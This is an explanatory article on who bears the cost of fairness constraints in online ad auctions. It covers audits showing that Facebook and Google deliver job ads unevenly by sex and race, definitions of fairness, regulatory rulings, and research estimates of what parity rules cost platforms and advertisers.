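# Who pays for fairness constraints on platform algorithms, and how markets respond

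## How ads are delivered and why audiences come out uneven

Online platforms such as Facebook and Google fund themselves largely by selling advertising space through automated auctions, one viewing at a time. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, and the platform's delivery algorithm then chooses which eligible ad to show each user at each moment. The resulting audience often has a different mix of sexes or races from the one the advertiser asked for, and regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to press platforms to correct the difference. Correcting it costs money, which may come from the platform, the advertiser, rival advertisers or users, depending largely on how regulators write the rule and how the platform implements it.

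AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes how the European non-profit bought German Facebook ads for real job openings, targeting them only by geographical area, which Facebook requires. Facebook showed the ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. It showed an ad for child care workers, which ran at the same time, to 6,456 women and 258 men. Both ads used the masculine form of the job title, so grammar does not explain the contrast. AlgorithmWatch had expected the two ads to reach roughly the same people because their targeting was the same, though it had not expected an even split between the sexes.

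### One auction, step by step

An employer has $100 to advertise a job on Facebook, which Meta owns. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the employer first chooses an objective (such as visits to its website), an audience and the ad's content. It also sets a budget, but usually no price. Under auto-bidding, the platform uses the budget and objective to bid for each user on the employer's behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the employer never learns the bids or what each user cost.

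Whenever a user scrolls towards a slot where an ad can go, Meta gathers the ads whose audience includes that user and ranks them by a score called total value:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to take that action. Ad quality is a score that drops if, for instance, users hide the ad or its wording is sensational. The ad with the highest total wins the slot and is shown to the user, which counts as one impression.

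Suppose the platform bids $2.00 a click for the employer and predicts a 1% chance that a woman will click on the ad. Multiplying the two gives 2 cents, and a quality score worth half a cent brings the total to 2.5 cents. A clothes retailer bids only $1.00 a click, but the platform predicts a 3% chance that she will click on its ad. With the same quality score, the retailer's total is 3.5 cents, so it wins the slot with half the employer's bid.

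Under a common pricing rule, the winner pays the least that would have kept it in first place. For the retailer, that is about 67 cents a click, because 67 cents times 3%, plus the half cent for quality, matches the employer's 2.5 cents. If the platform had predicted a 4% chance of a click, the price would have been 50 cents. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) describes this discount as a subsidy that platforms give to ads they expect a user to like, because a bored or annoyed user stops browsing and leaves the platform with fewer slots to sell.

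Impressions are easy to confuse with reach, the number of different people who saw an ad at least once. An ad shown five times to one person has five impressions and a reach of one. The difference matters when someone claims that an ad "got to" as many women as men, because the claim could be true for reach but false for impressions.

### Rival bidders and the price of women's attention

If the clothes retailer wants only women, it outbids the employer for them but stays out of auctions for men, where the employer's 2.5 cents may well be enough to win. The employer's ad then goes mostly to men, even though the employer asked for both sexes and bid the same for each. This is competitive spillover, in which an ad loses a group of users because other advertisers bid more for them.

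In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found uneven delivery of a Facebook ad that read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They ran it in 191 countries and targeted all men and women aged 18 or over. Their maximum bid was 20 cents a click, which they raised to at most 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries. Their figures by age group add up to about 2.53 million impressions for men and 1.98 million for women. Men received 45% more impressions than women among 35- to 44-year-olds and 15% more among 18- to 24-year-olds.

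These counts probably understate the gap in reach. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did, so a given number of impressions reached fewer women than men.

Several obvious explanations for the gap in reach fail. Women clicked on the ad more than men, at 0.167% of impressions against 0.131%, so the algorithm could not simply have learned that women were uninterested. Lambrecht and Tucker also cite figures showing that women used Facebook more actively than men, so a shortage of women on the platform does not explain the gap. The algorithm does not seem to have absorbed each country's prejudices either, since the gap did not vary significantly with women's schooling, women's share in the labour market or a World Bank index of equality.

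The remaining explanation for why the ad reached fewer women was price. Facebook published suggested bids for each demographic group at the time, and Lambrecht and Tucker found that it advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more for women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. The premium was concentrated between the ages of 25 and 44, roughly where the ad's shortfall among women was largest. They also had data from an unrelated online retailer, whose female visitors were more likely than its male visitors to add something to their basket after clicking. A retailer can therefore rationally bid more to reach women, and outbid a careers website in the same auctions.

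The careers site paid almost exactly the same average price per click for men and women, about 12 cents, which seems to contradict the explanation that women cost more to reach. But the site had set one maximum bid for everybody, so it plausibly won only the women it could reach within that bid, and the more expensive ones were left out of the average. Nobody outside Facebook could observe this, and Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on the role of rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". They repeated the campaign on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, and men received more impressions on all three. The split was most uneven on Instagram, with 9,595 impressions for men and 1,560 for women, but men also clicked more there, so price cannot explain all of the difference.

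Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran a more controlled test in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran the same ad with the same targeting on Facebook and changed only the daily budget, from $1 up to $50. If women cost more to reach, ads with smaller budgets should reach proportionally fewer of them. The results fit this prediction, with an audience that was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. When they targeted all US users, the correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88.

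### What the platform predicts about people

Competition from other advertisers cannot explain the skew in the German job ads. The truck driver ad and the child care ad ran at the same time to the same eligible users and so faced the same rivals, yet the first went mostly to men and the second mostly to women. The remaining possible explanation is the estimated action rate. If the employer bids $2.00, as before, and the platform predicts that a man will click with a probability of 1.5% and a woman with a probability of 1%, the ad scores 3.5 cents for him and 2.5 cents for her. Because of this optimisation for relevance, the ad will win more auctions for men even if no other advertiser cares about users' sex.

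Ali and colleagues isolated it by running ads together with the same audience, budget and hours, and varying only the content. They advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. All the ads linked to real listings and told Facebook to look for clicks. Among the results:

| Job advertised | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
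| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Facebook reports ad delivery by sex and region but not by race, so the researchers used region to infer race. They used North Carolina's public voter records to select white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, and uploaded both groups as a single target audience. The region where an ad was shown then indicated the viewer's likely race. The researchers could not classify the showings outside the chosen regions, which were about a tenth of the total.

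Two further experiments help show where the predictions come from. In one, the researchers ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics for six and a half hours, then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the proportions of men and women in the audiences had reversed, while the rate at which each sex clicked had not changed significantly. In the other, they made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the image data. Across all US users, the squares made from masculine pictures went to an audience of about 58% men, and those made from feminine pictures to one of about 44%. The results for the visible versions were no different. Users cannot have reacted to a picture they could not see, so Facebook must have classified the images by machine and steered the ads accordingly from the start.

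This is strong evidence that the platform's own predictions skew delivery, but not that those predictions are wrong. Perhaps more men than women really would click on an ad for lumberjacks. Whether that would excuse the result depends on what one means by fair.

### Whether the skew persists

Both studies date from 2019, and Meta has since changed its advertising rules, but later tests of job ads in Europe gave similar results. Global Witness, a campaign group, posted real job ads on Facebook in Britain without targeting by sex. Men made up 96% of those who saw an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. Ekklesia reports that in a further round covering six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic jobs, and that in the Netherlands 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women.

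Two public bodies have since ruled against Meta. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). In October 2025, the French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, found indirect discrimination by sex, meaning that a seemingly neutral system puts one sex at a disadvantage. Meta rejected the French ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025) and disputed the Dutch institute's jurisdiction.

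The rulings are recent, but the Global Witness research behind the Dutch one is some years old, so they are weaker evidence about delivery today than their dates suggest. A later account from the complainant's side is more telling. In an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group behind the complaint recalls Meta acknowledging at the hearing that it uses a user's sex, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which ad.

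*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include several Meta employees, examined 181,890 tests that advertisers ran in spring 2025. In each test an advertiser compared versions of a campaign, and Meta randomly assigned users to be eligible for one version. The people who saw each version still differed. Across characteristics such as sex, age and a summary of past behaviour, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a difference that matters. Burtch and colleagues regard this divergence as intended, because the test then shows the advertiser what would happen in normal use.

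The content of the ads may not explain all of the imbalance, because many of the versions also differed in budget, targeting or placement. When the researchers kept only tests with matching settings, the imbalance shrank considerably, and in the handful with the strictest settings it disappeared. The tests covered ads of every kind, so the figures do not show how often a job ad goes mainly to one sex.

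Audits of Google have found milder skews. AlgorithmWatch had seen gaps of at most 20 percentage points there, in no consistent direction, but it had to set its Google bids by hand, so the results are not directly comparable with Facebook's. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, audited a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search in 2024. Over 31 weeks, a campaign that told Google to maximise clicks gave 55.0% of its impressions to men (99% confidence interval 54.8% to 55.4%). A parallel campaign that maximised conversions, meaning further clicks inside the agency's website, showed no consistent skew toward either sex. Men clicked more often than women in the click campaign, which may explain its skew. Impressions shown to women also cost more when the agency targeted each sex directly, as expected if spillover were a cause. Corpus and Koenecke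 could not separate the causes from outside Google.

Whether 55% male counts as a skew depends on the benchmark. The agency wanted to match the state's population, which is half men and half women. But people who search Google for business terms may not be evenly split, and Corpus and Koenecke cite an estimate from the marketing platform SimilarWeb that 58% of users are male. Compared with that estimate, the campaign leaned slightly towards women.

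### Three definitions of a fair audience

An ad's eligible audience is the active users who match the advertiser's targeting. Suppose an employer's ad has an eligible audience of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women would click if they saw it. The employer can afford 300 impressions, one per person, and the delivery algorithm predicts clicks perfectly, so it shows the ad to those 300 people.

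This outcome meets two definitions of fairness and fails a third. It fails statistical parity, which requires that groups see an ad in proportion to their share of the eligible audience, because women are half of that audience but receive a third of the impressions. It satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires that the ad reach the same share of the people in each group who would click, because everyone who would click sees it. It also satisfies predictive parity, which requires that the people who see the ad click at the same rate in each group, because everyone who sees it clicks.

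Statistical parity would require showing the ad to 150 men and 150 women. Even if the platform predicts every click perfectly, only 150 of the 200 interested men see the ad, while all 100 interested women do, so equality of opportunity fails. The other 50 women who see it do not click, so the women's click rate falls to 67% while the men's stays at 100%, and predictive parity fails as well. Total clicks fall from 300 to 250.

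The conflict does not come from the choice of numbers. For any group,

share who see the ad = share who would click × share of those people who see it ÷ click rate among viewers

Equality of opportunity makes the second term on the right equal for men and women, and predictive parity makes the click rate equal. If the share who would click still differs between them, the share who see the ad must differ too. Trivial cases aside, equality of opportunity, predictive parity and statistical parity can all hold only when men and women are equally interested. Statistical parity can therefore fail even when the platform predicts perfectly, as Baumann and colleagues note.

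The choice of fairness measure therefore depends largely on whether ad delivery should respect differences in interest. Someone who thinks it should will be content with equality of opportunity or predictive parity. But past disadvantage can shape interest. Meta's own paper gives the example of women who express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in physics, and an algorithm that follows their clicks passes that disadvantage on. Statistical parity is also far easier to check, because anyone can count impressions, but nobody observes whether a person who never saw an ad would have clicked on it.

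### The law and the bill

US federal statutes forbid discrimination in housing, employment and credit. The ban extends to advertising because people who never hear of a flat, a job or a loan are unlikely to apply for it. In employment law, a neutral practice may be unlawful even without intent to discriminate if it has a particularly negative effect on one group, although Lambrecht and Tucker observed in 2019 that courts had not settled how this applies to targeted ads. Under a settlement with civil rights groups that year, Facebook stopped advertisers in the three areas from targeting by age, sex or ZIP code. Since 2023, following a further settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, it has also adjusted bids in all three areas to bring audiences closer to statistical parity.

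Rules of this kind can conflict with one another. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out their audience by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook refused the ads because an employment ad may not exclude either sex.

A fairness rule does not determine who bears its cost. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing a cost, regardless of who is legally responsible for it, and pass-through for the share of a firm's added cost that it shifts to its customers. If a fairness rule costs a platform $100 and the platform recovers $60 by charging advertisers more, pass-through is 60%, and the incidence is $60 on advertisers and $40 on the platform. Users may bear some of the cost too. When ad prices rise, an employer with a fixed budget buys fewer ads, so some people who would have seen the job never do.

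## How a fairness rule changes the auction and creates a cost

Without a fairness rule, the platform gives each impression to the ad with the highest total value, which maximizes the sum over all impressions. Statistical parity forces it to give some impressions to other ads. Each switch reduces the sum by the difference between the two ads' total values, and these reductions add up to the cost of the rule.

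Suppose 100 men and 100 women have one ad slot each, and two ads compete for all 200 slots. In this example, an ad's total value is its advertiser's bid for the impression, without click predictions or quality scores. A job advertiser bids 4 cents for anyone, and a clothes retailer bids 2 cents for a man and 7 cents for a woman. The job ad wins every man's slot and the retailer's ad wins every woman's, for a combined total value of 1,100 cents.

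Parity requires the job ad to reach the same share of men as of women, but that share can be any size. The table shows the total value for several shares, and for a case where the retailer bids only 5 to reach a woman.

| Who sees the job ad | Total if retailer bids 7 for women | Total if retailer bids 5 for women |
|---|---|---|
| All men, no women (no rule) | 1,100 | 900 |
| Nobody | 900 | 700 |
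| Half of each group | 850 | 750 |
| Everybody | 800 | 800 |

If the retailer bids 7, the way to comply that loses the least value is to stop showing the job ad. This loses 200 of the 1,100 in value without the rule, so the price of fairness, meaning the share of value lost, is 18%. If the retailer bids 5, the way that loses the least is to show the job ad to everybody, which loses 100 of 900, or 11%.

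### A bonus for one group and a penalty for the other

The platform's problem is to choose the share of men and the share of women who see the job ad so that total value is as large as possible, subject to the two shares being equal. A standard technique replaces the requirement with a price. The platform maximises

total value − λ × (men's share − women's share)

with the shares in percentage points. The price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At the right price, a platform that simply maximises this expression ends up with equal shares.

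Each group has 100 members, so showing the job ad to one more man widens the gap by one percentage point and costs the platform λ, while showing it to one more woman narrows the gap and earns λ. The platform therefore runs its usual auction as though the job ad bid 4 − λ for men, the over-served group, and 4 + λ for women, the under-served group. If the groups differ in size, the adjustment per person is larger in the smaller group, because each member is a larger share of that group.

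The effect of raising λ from zero depends on the retailer's bid for women. If the retailer bids 7, the job ad loses the men once λ passes 2 but wins the women only once λ passes 3. Between 2 and 3 it wins neither group, so parity holds only because the ad reaches nobody. If the retailer bids 5, the job ad wins the women once λ passes 1 and keeps the men until λ reaches 2, so between 1 and 2 it wins both groups.

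A platform could also fix λ in advance and accept whatever gap remains. *Online Advertisement Allocation Under Customer Choices and Algorithmic Fairness* similarly adds a fairness measure to the value the platform maximises. A fixed λ limits what the platform will give up for any one impression, but it does not guarantee parity.

In the model of Baumann and colleagues, the platform shows an employer's ad to everyone whose predicted chance of clicking exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is what another ad would earn divided by what the employer bids per click. Statistical parity sets a separate cut-off for each group, lower for the under-served group and higher for the other. Equality of opportunity also leads to one cut-off per group. Under predictive parity, if the click rate that both groups must share is below one group's average, the platform may do best by showing the ad to the members of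 that group who are least likely to click.

### Why the last corrections cost the most

The retailer in the example bids the same for every woman, so each woman costs the platform the same to switch, but real bids vary. Suppose the retailer's bids for women are spread evenly from 4 to 10 cents, which keeps the average at 7. A tiny bonus then lets the job ad win the women for whom the two ads are nearly tied. Switching the first ten women costs about 3 cents in total, the next ten cost 9, and the last ten cost 57. Switching all 100 costs 300 cents, so the first tenth of the correction accounts for only a hundredth of the total cost.

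The platform can also close the gap by taking the job ad away from men, at a cost of 2 cents each. The cheapest way to reach parity combines both methods and shows the job ad to a third of each group. About 33 women gain the ad, at a cost of 33 cents, and 67 men lose it, at a cost of 133 cents. The total of about 167 cents is less than the 200 cents that parity cost when the retailer bid 7 cents for every woman.

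Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, give a general argument for this pattern. If a platform tosses a coin before each impression to choose between the auction that ignores fairness and the cheapest auction that achieves parity, it closes half the gap at half the cost of full parity. The best auction for closing half the gap costs no more than this, so the first half of a correction never costs more than the second half.

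Correcting a large skew can also cost little. In another example from Celis and colleagues, one advertiser bids slightly more than its rival for men and slightly less for women, so its audience is entirely male. Suppose it bids 1.01 for men and 0.99 for women, while the rival bids 1 for everyone. With 100 users of each sex, splitting both groups evenly between the two ads lowers total value only from 201 to 200. The cost of parity depends on how far apart the bids are, which can't be determined from the audience figures alone.

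### Levelling up or levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by giving the better-served group less, with no gain to the other. Dropping the job ad is a pure case, since 100 men lose it and no woman gains it. Philosophers use such cases to argue against valuing equality for its own sake, because the more equal outcome is better for nobody. The problem also occurs outside advertising. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies fairness constraints on automated decisions that leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

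The job ad bids 4 cents. When the retailer bids 7 for women, showing the job ad to one more man and one more woman gains the platform 2 cents on the man and loses it 3 on the woman, so the platform prefers to show the ad to fewer people. When the retailer bids 5, the same pair gains 2 cents and loses 1, so the platform prefers to show it to more. In general, the cheapest parity levels up if the job ad's bid is higher than the average rival bid across the two groups, weighted by their size, and levels down if it is lower. The average rival bid is 4.5 cents in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

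Levelling down caps the platform's loss. Even if the retailer bid 20 for women, the platform could drop the job ad and lose only 200 cents, the extra value that the ad brought in from men. An employer is therefore most likely to have its ad dropped when the ad competes with the highest bids.

Baumann and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who were equally likely to click. The employer's ad was worth 0.20 per click, and showing a man something else was worth 0.03. Once the researchers raised the value of showing a woman something else to about 0.35, the platform's cheapest way to satisfy any of the fairness definitions was to show the ad to nobody. The comparison above predicts roughly this point, because the average of 0.03 and 0.35 is 0.19 and the ad is worth at most 0.20, even for someone certain to click.

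A regulator can prevent levelling down by also requiring the job ad to keep its total number of impressions. In the original example, the ad would then reach 50 men and 50 women, for a total value of 850. This costs the platform 50 cents more than dropping the ad. The platform now needs a second multiplier, a flat bonus on every impression of the job ad regardless of sex. A flat bonus of 0.5 and a λ of 2.5 bring the job ad's scores to 2 for men and 7 for women. The job ad then ties with the retailer for every impression, and the platform splits the ties evenly.

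This second requirement removes the cap. If the retailer bid 20 for women, holding the job ad at 100 impressions would cost 900 cents instead of 200. When Baumann and colleagues fixed the number of impressions in their simulation, the platform's loss also kept rising with the rivals' bids. Women gained impressions and men lost them, so even with a fixed total, some people no longer see an ad they would have seen. Only showing the ad to everybody prevents this, and that is the most expensive option in the original example.

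Regulators do not always include such a requirement. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta could meet the targets in its settlement with the US Department of Justice by showing ads less to the better-served group, because the targets do not prevent total impressions from falling.

### Building the correction into the auction

The example assumes that the platform knows every bid and cares about their sum. In practice it earns what advertisers pay, which is usually less than what they would be willing to pay. The economist Roger Myerson solved the problem of earning the most from bidders whose true values are hidden. The seller converts each bid into a "virtual value":

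virtual value = bid − (1 − F) ÷ f

Here F is the probability that this advertiser's value is no higher than the bid, and f is the probability density at the bid. If an advertiser's values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a bid of 7 has a virtual value of 4. The advertiser with the highest virtual value wins, provided that value is above zero.

Celis and colleagues add fairness bounds to this auction. For each ad, the platform sets a minimum and a maximum share of the audience from each group. They prove that the auction with the highest revenue within these bounds still awards the slot to the ad with the highest score, but the score is now the virtual value plus a fixed amount for each combination of ad and group. The Lagrange multipliers determine these amounts. A minimum share for women, for instance, raises an ad's score for women and lowers it for men, because each additional man in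 the audience raises the number of women the ad needs.

Since the added amount does not depend on the bid, a higher bid never hurts an advertiser's chance of winning. With the right payment rule, advertisers then have no reason to misstate their value. The bounds can differ between ads, so a platform could require parity for job ads but let clothing retailers target women. Within each group, an employer can still pay more for the users it values most, such as those already looking for work.

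To use this design, the platform must know each user's group and how every advertiser's values are distributed within each group. Celis and colleagues assume a fixed set of campaigns, while real ones constantly start and stop. The upper limit they prove on the computing time needed to find the right amounts grows with at least the seventh power of the number of advertisers, although in practice it may take far less. The bounds apply to an ad's proportions, not its total, so they allow levelling down. They also count only impressions, so an advertiser could satisfy them with an ad designed to appeal to just one sex.

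### Treating similar users alike

Other designs ignore groups and require that similar individuals have similar chances of seeing each ad. An auction that the highest bid always wins does this poorly. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of two similarly qualified users, Alice and Bob, and two job ads. If one employer slightly outbids the other for Alice and is slightly outbid for Bob, Alice sees only one job and Bob only the other, even if one job is much better.

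Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, replace the auction with a lottery in which an ad's chance of winning is proportional to its bid. If the two employers bid 1.05 and 1.00 for Alice, and the reverse for Bob, Alice sees the first job 51% of the time and Bob sees it 49% of the time. If every advertiser's bids for two users are within 10% of each other, the users' chances of seeing an ad differ by less than 5 percentage points. The same limit holds for the chance of seeing any ad from a set, such as all the well-paid jobs.

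The price of this smoothness is that low bidders sometimes win. The platform can reduce the loss by raising bids to a power ℓ before the lottery, which favours the top bidder. With k advertisers (at least nine), Chawla and colleagues guarantee the platform at least this share of the value it would have had without any fairness rule:

(k − 1)^(−1/ℓ) × (k − 1)/k + 1/k

For ℓ = 1, the guarantee is 20% with 10 advertisers and 2% with 100. For ℓ = 4, it is 62% with 10 advertisers and 32% with 100, but bids within 10% of each other can produce chances that differ by up to 19 percentage points.

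These guarantees are pessimistic, but the platform's share of the value can indeed fall as the number of advertisers grows. Chawla and Jagadeesan explain this with a case in which one advertiser values the user far more than the others do. If one ad bids 1 and a hundred bid 0.1, the lottery gives the top ad a one in eleven chance, and the platform keeps 18% of the value.

Their alternative starts by giving every ad a 100% chance of winning the impression, then lowers the chances until they add up to 100%, with most of the reduction falling on low bidders. In the same case, the top ad wins 90% of the time and the platform keeps 91% of the value. They prove that the basic version keeps at least 75% of the value however many advertisers take part. However, the chances change more sharply with bids, so bids within 10% of each other can lead to chances that differ by up to 17 points. The fairness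 guarantee also covers single ads but not every set of ads.

None of this would fix the job ad's problem. Under the plain lottery, 67% of the men and 36% of the women in the original example would see the ad. Total value would be 924, only slightly more than the maximum of 900 under full parity. The lotteries guarantee similar outcomes only for users whom all advertisers value similarly, and the clothes retailer values men and women very differently.

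Chawla and colleagues consider a stricter rule for competition between different kinds of ad. Within each category, equally qualified users must have equal chances of seeing an ad, whatever other advertisers bid. This rule can destroy most of the ads' value. Suppose nine users each want ads from a different category, and a tenth, the "jack of all trades", qualifies for all nine. The tenth user has one slot, so their chances of seeing the nine ads add up to at most 100%, and the rule holds each of the other users to the same chance. Together, those nine then get at most one useful impression on average, instead of nine. Total value falls from 10 to 2, and the tenth user is no better off, so this is levelling down again. With c categories, the platform can keep as little as 2/(c + 1) of the value.

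One proposal is to ask users which ad categories they care about and promise each user that nobody else will see more ads from those categories. If each user names one category, the platform keeps at least half of the value it would get without the constraint, and no rule that decides as users arrive can guarantee more. But the promise covers only the categories users name, so a woman who would welcome a job ad but didn't think to ask for one can still miss it because a retailer bids more.

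### Leaving the auction alone

In *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023), Livni Navon, Peale and colleagues doubt that platforms would adopt a new auction even if it cost them little revenue. They argue that it would be expensive to build, harder for advertisers to understand, and useful only for the goals its designers had in mind. They propose that the employer, or software bidding on its behalf, instead adjust its bids until it gets the audience it wants.

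The employer maximises the value of its clicks within a budget, subject to a minimum share μ of clicks from women. The optimal bids per click take a familiar form:

bid for a woman = (value of her click + β × (1 − μ)) ÷ α

bid for a man = (value of his click − β × μ) ÷ α

Here β is the multiplier on the minimum share, and α, the multiplier on the budget, measures how much an extra dollar of budget would be worth to the employer. Women again receive a bonus and men a penalty.

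The effect of a fairness rule depends heavily on whether the employer may bid differently for each group. In an example from Livni Navon and colleagues, an employer has $5 to reach a population of 50 people in group A and 50 in group B. Each person costs $0.10, $0.40 or $1, and group A has fewer cheap members. If the employer can bid differently for each group, it reaches 25 people in each at $0.10 a person. That total of 50 is as many as $5 could buy with no fairness rule. If it must bid the same for both groups and also reach them equally, it has to bid $1 for everyone, and the money runs out after about 21 people.

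Rules against unequal treatment can therefore make equal outcomes more expensive. Livni Navon and colleagues note that US guidance on job ads doesn't make clear whether employers must bid equally for different groups or reach them equally. Unless platforms drop policies like the one that blocked Lambrecht and Tucker's separate campaigns, only the platforms' own auto-bidding can adjust bids to equalize reach.

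The approach doesn't require the platform to redesign anything, but it can't ensure that the correction will happen, because each employer has to want it. The bidding formula also assumes that the employer knows the price of every user, although Livni Navon and colleagues describe a version that learns as it goes. They study one such bidder at a time and leave open what happens when many adjust their bids at once. Their minimum is a ratio, so an employer can always satisfy it by showing no ads. This is mathematically convenient because a solution always exists, but when the budget is tight, showing no ads may be the only solution.

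All these calculations hold rival bids fixed. In *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay model advertisers who change their spending in response to the rule. They find that simply making employers bid equally for all groups can weaken competition and, in some cases, widen the gap in who sees the ads. If the platform also raises the employer's bid or budget until exposure is equal, competition may intensify enough to increase the platform's revenue, which would make the price of fairness, measured in revenue, negative.

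## How large the cost is

Most estimates of what a parity rule costs a platform are below 5% of the revenue or value at stake. There are fewer estimates for advertisers, and they range from almost nothing to nearly half of what the advertiser's money buys. None of these figures comes from a platform's own ad revenue. Researchers have replayed old bids, simulated users or paid for campaigns themselves, and the clearest live test by a company, LinkedIn, concerned search results rather than ads.

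### Replaying old bids

To estimate what their fair auction would cost a platform, Celis and colleagues used bids from Yahoo's search auctions between June 2002 and June 2003. The data contains about 20 million bids by 10,475 advertisers on the top 1,000 keywords, but it does not show who was searching. So for each pair of keywords that shared at least two advertisers, they treated the people searching for one keyword as one group and the people searching for the other as a second group.

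This gave them 14,380 pairs of keywords. Many were already fairly balanced, so they kept the 3,282 pairs in which some advertiser won less than 30% of its slots on one of the two keywords. For each pair they calculated the revenue of Myerson's auction with no fairness rule. They then ran their own auction, raising each advertiser's guaranteed share on each keyword from 0 to 50%. At 50%, every advertiser's slots split evenly between the two keywords, and the platform still lost less than 5% of its revenue on average. The loss also stayed below 5% with groups of up to six keywords.

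The rule permits levelling down, but levelling down explains little of this result, because on average less than 5% of the slots moved from one advertiser to another.

The figure is hard to apply to job ads, because some features of the test raise it and others lower it. Celis and colleagues raised it by choosing lopsided keyword pairs and by applying the constraint to every advertiser, whereas real rules cover only housing, employment and credit. But they paired keywords by the advertisers they share, which lowers the figure by favouring cases where the same firms want both kinds of user. The worst spillover for a job ad comes from a retailer that wants only women, and the data probably contain no equivalent. The bids are also more than twenty years old, and advertisers in the replay could not change them in response to the rule.

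### Simulating the people who never saw the ad

Baumann and colleagues simulated users because old bids cannot be used to tell whether a person who never saw an ad would have clicked on it, which is needed to test equality of opportunity. They gave each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women a chance of clicking on an employer's ad, drawn from a distribution in which most people are very unlikely to click and a few are nearly certain to. The men's average chance was 4.8%. The platform earns a fixed sum per click on the job ad, or another fixed sum for showing the person something else.

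They varied how the women differed from the men, ran each setting 30 times, and compared the platform's total value under each fairness rule with its total value without one.

| Scenario | How women differ from men | Cost of fairness to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not at all | None |
| B | Showing them something else earns more (spillover) | The same for every definition of fairness; it rises with the spillover, then falls |
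| C | They are less likely to click | Up to 4% for statistical parity; about 0.01% for predictive parity, and similarly little for equality of opportunity |
| D | Both | Highest for statistical parity; it also rises, then falls |

The 4% comes from the most extreme version of scenario C, in which women click with an average probability of 0.5%. The model's formulas show why the definitions differ so much there. Without any rule, the platform shows the job ad to about 16% of the men and less than 2% of the women. But the ad reaches about 97% of the people in each group who would click, and between a quarter and a third of the viewers of each sex click. Equality of opportunity and predictive parity therefore almost hold without enforcement.

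Statistical parity requires the platform to show the ad to equal shares of both groups, instead of 16% of one and 2% of the other. The cheapest way to do this is to show it to about 13% of each. Roughly 114 more women then see the ad, and nearly all of them have no real chance of clicking. Showing it to each of them costs the platform almost the full 0.03 it would have earned by showing her something else. This adds up to about 3.4, most of the platform's loss, compared with a total value of about 106.

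The other two definitions cost very little only if the platform can pick out the few keen people. More than a quarter of the simulated viewers click, but in Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM campaign fewer than one impression in 500 led to a click. If a platform can only guess that men are slightly keener than women, its cut-off may take in most of the men and few of the women, and restoring equality of opportunity would then cost more. Baumann and colleagues also found that fairness cost much more when clicks were more common and the sexes differed more in how often they clicked.

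In scenario B, men and women are equally interested, so meeting one definition of fairness meets them all. By the model's formulas, the platform's percentage loss peaks at about 1.6%, then falls because of levelling down. Once the platform drops the job ad altogether, its absolute loss stops growing while its earnings from other ads continue to rise, so the percentage shrinks even though no one sees the job ad any more. A low price of fairness can therefore be a bad sign for job seekers.

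Fixing the job ad's total number of impressions to prevent levelling down raised the platform's costs in B, C and D, with the largest increase where there was spillover. By the model's formulas, when showing a woman something else is worth 1, the highest value tested, the platform loses about 0.5% if it is allowed to drop the job ad and about 3.9% if it must keep the ad's total impressions fixed.

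These percentages apply only to the auctions in which the job ad was a contender. Baumann and colleagues note that even 4% could be substantial in an industry with revenue of nearly $100 billion a year. But if housing, job and credit ads were contenders for, for example, one slot in ten, a 4% loss on those slots would be 0.4% of all revenue, or $400 million a year. Baumann and colleagues assume that showing something else in place of the job ad is worth the same for every woman. In practice a platform could start with the women whose slots are cheapest, so they expect real costs might be lower.

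Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, extended this model to ads that people may see but not understand, such as health campaigns. They subtracted a social cost from the platform's value when people missed the ad or could not understand it. Fairness rules again cost little, at most a couple of percentage points. Equality of opportunity cost the most in every scenario, while parity of exposure, their version of statistical parity, stayed close to the unconstrained result.

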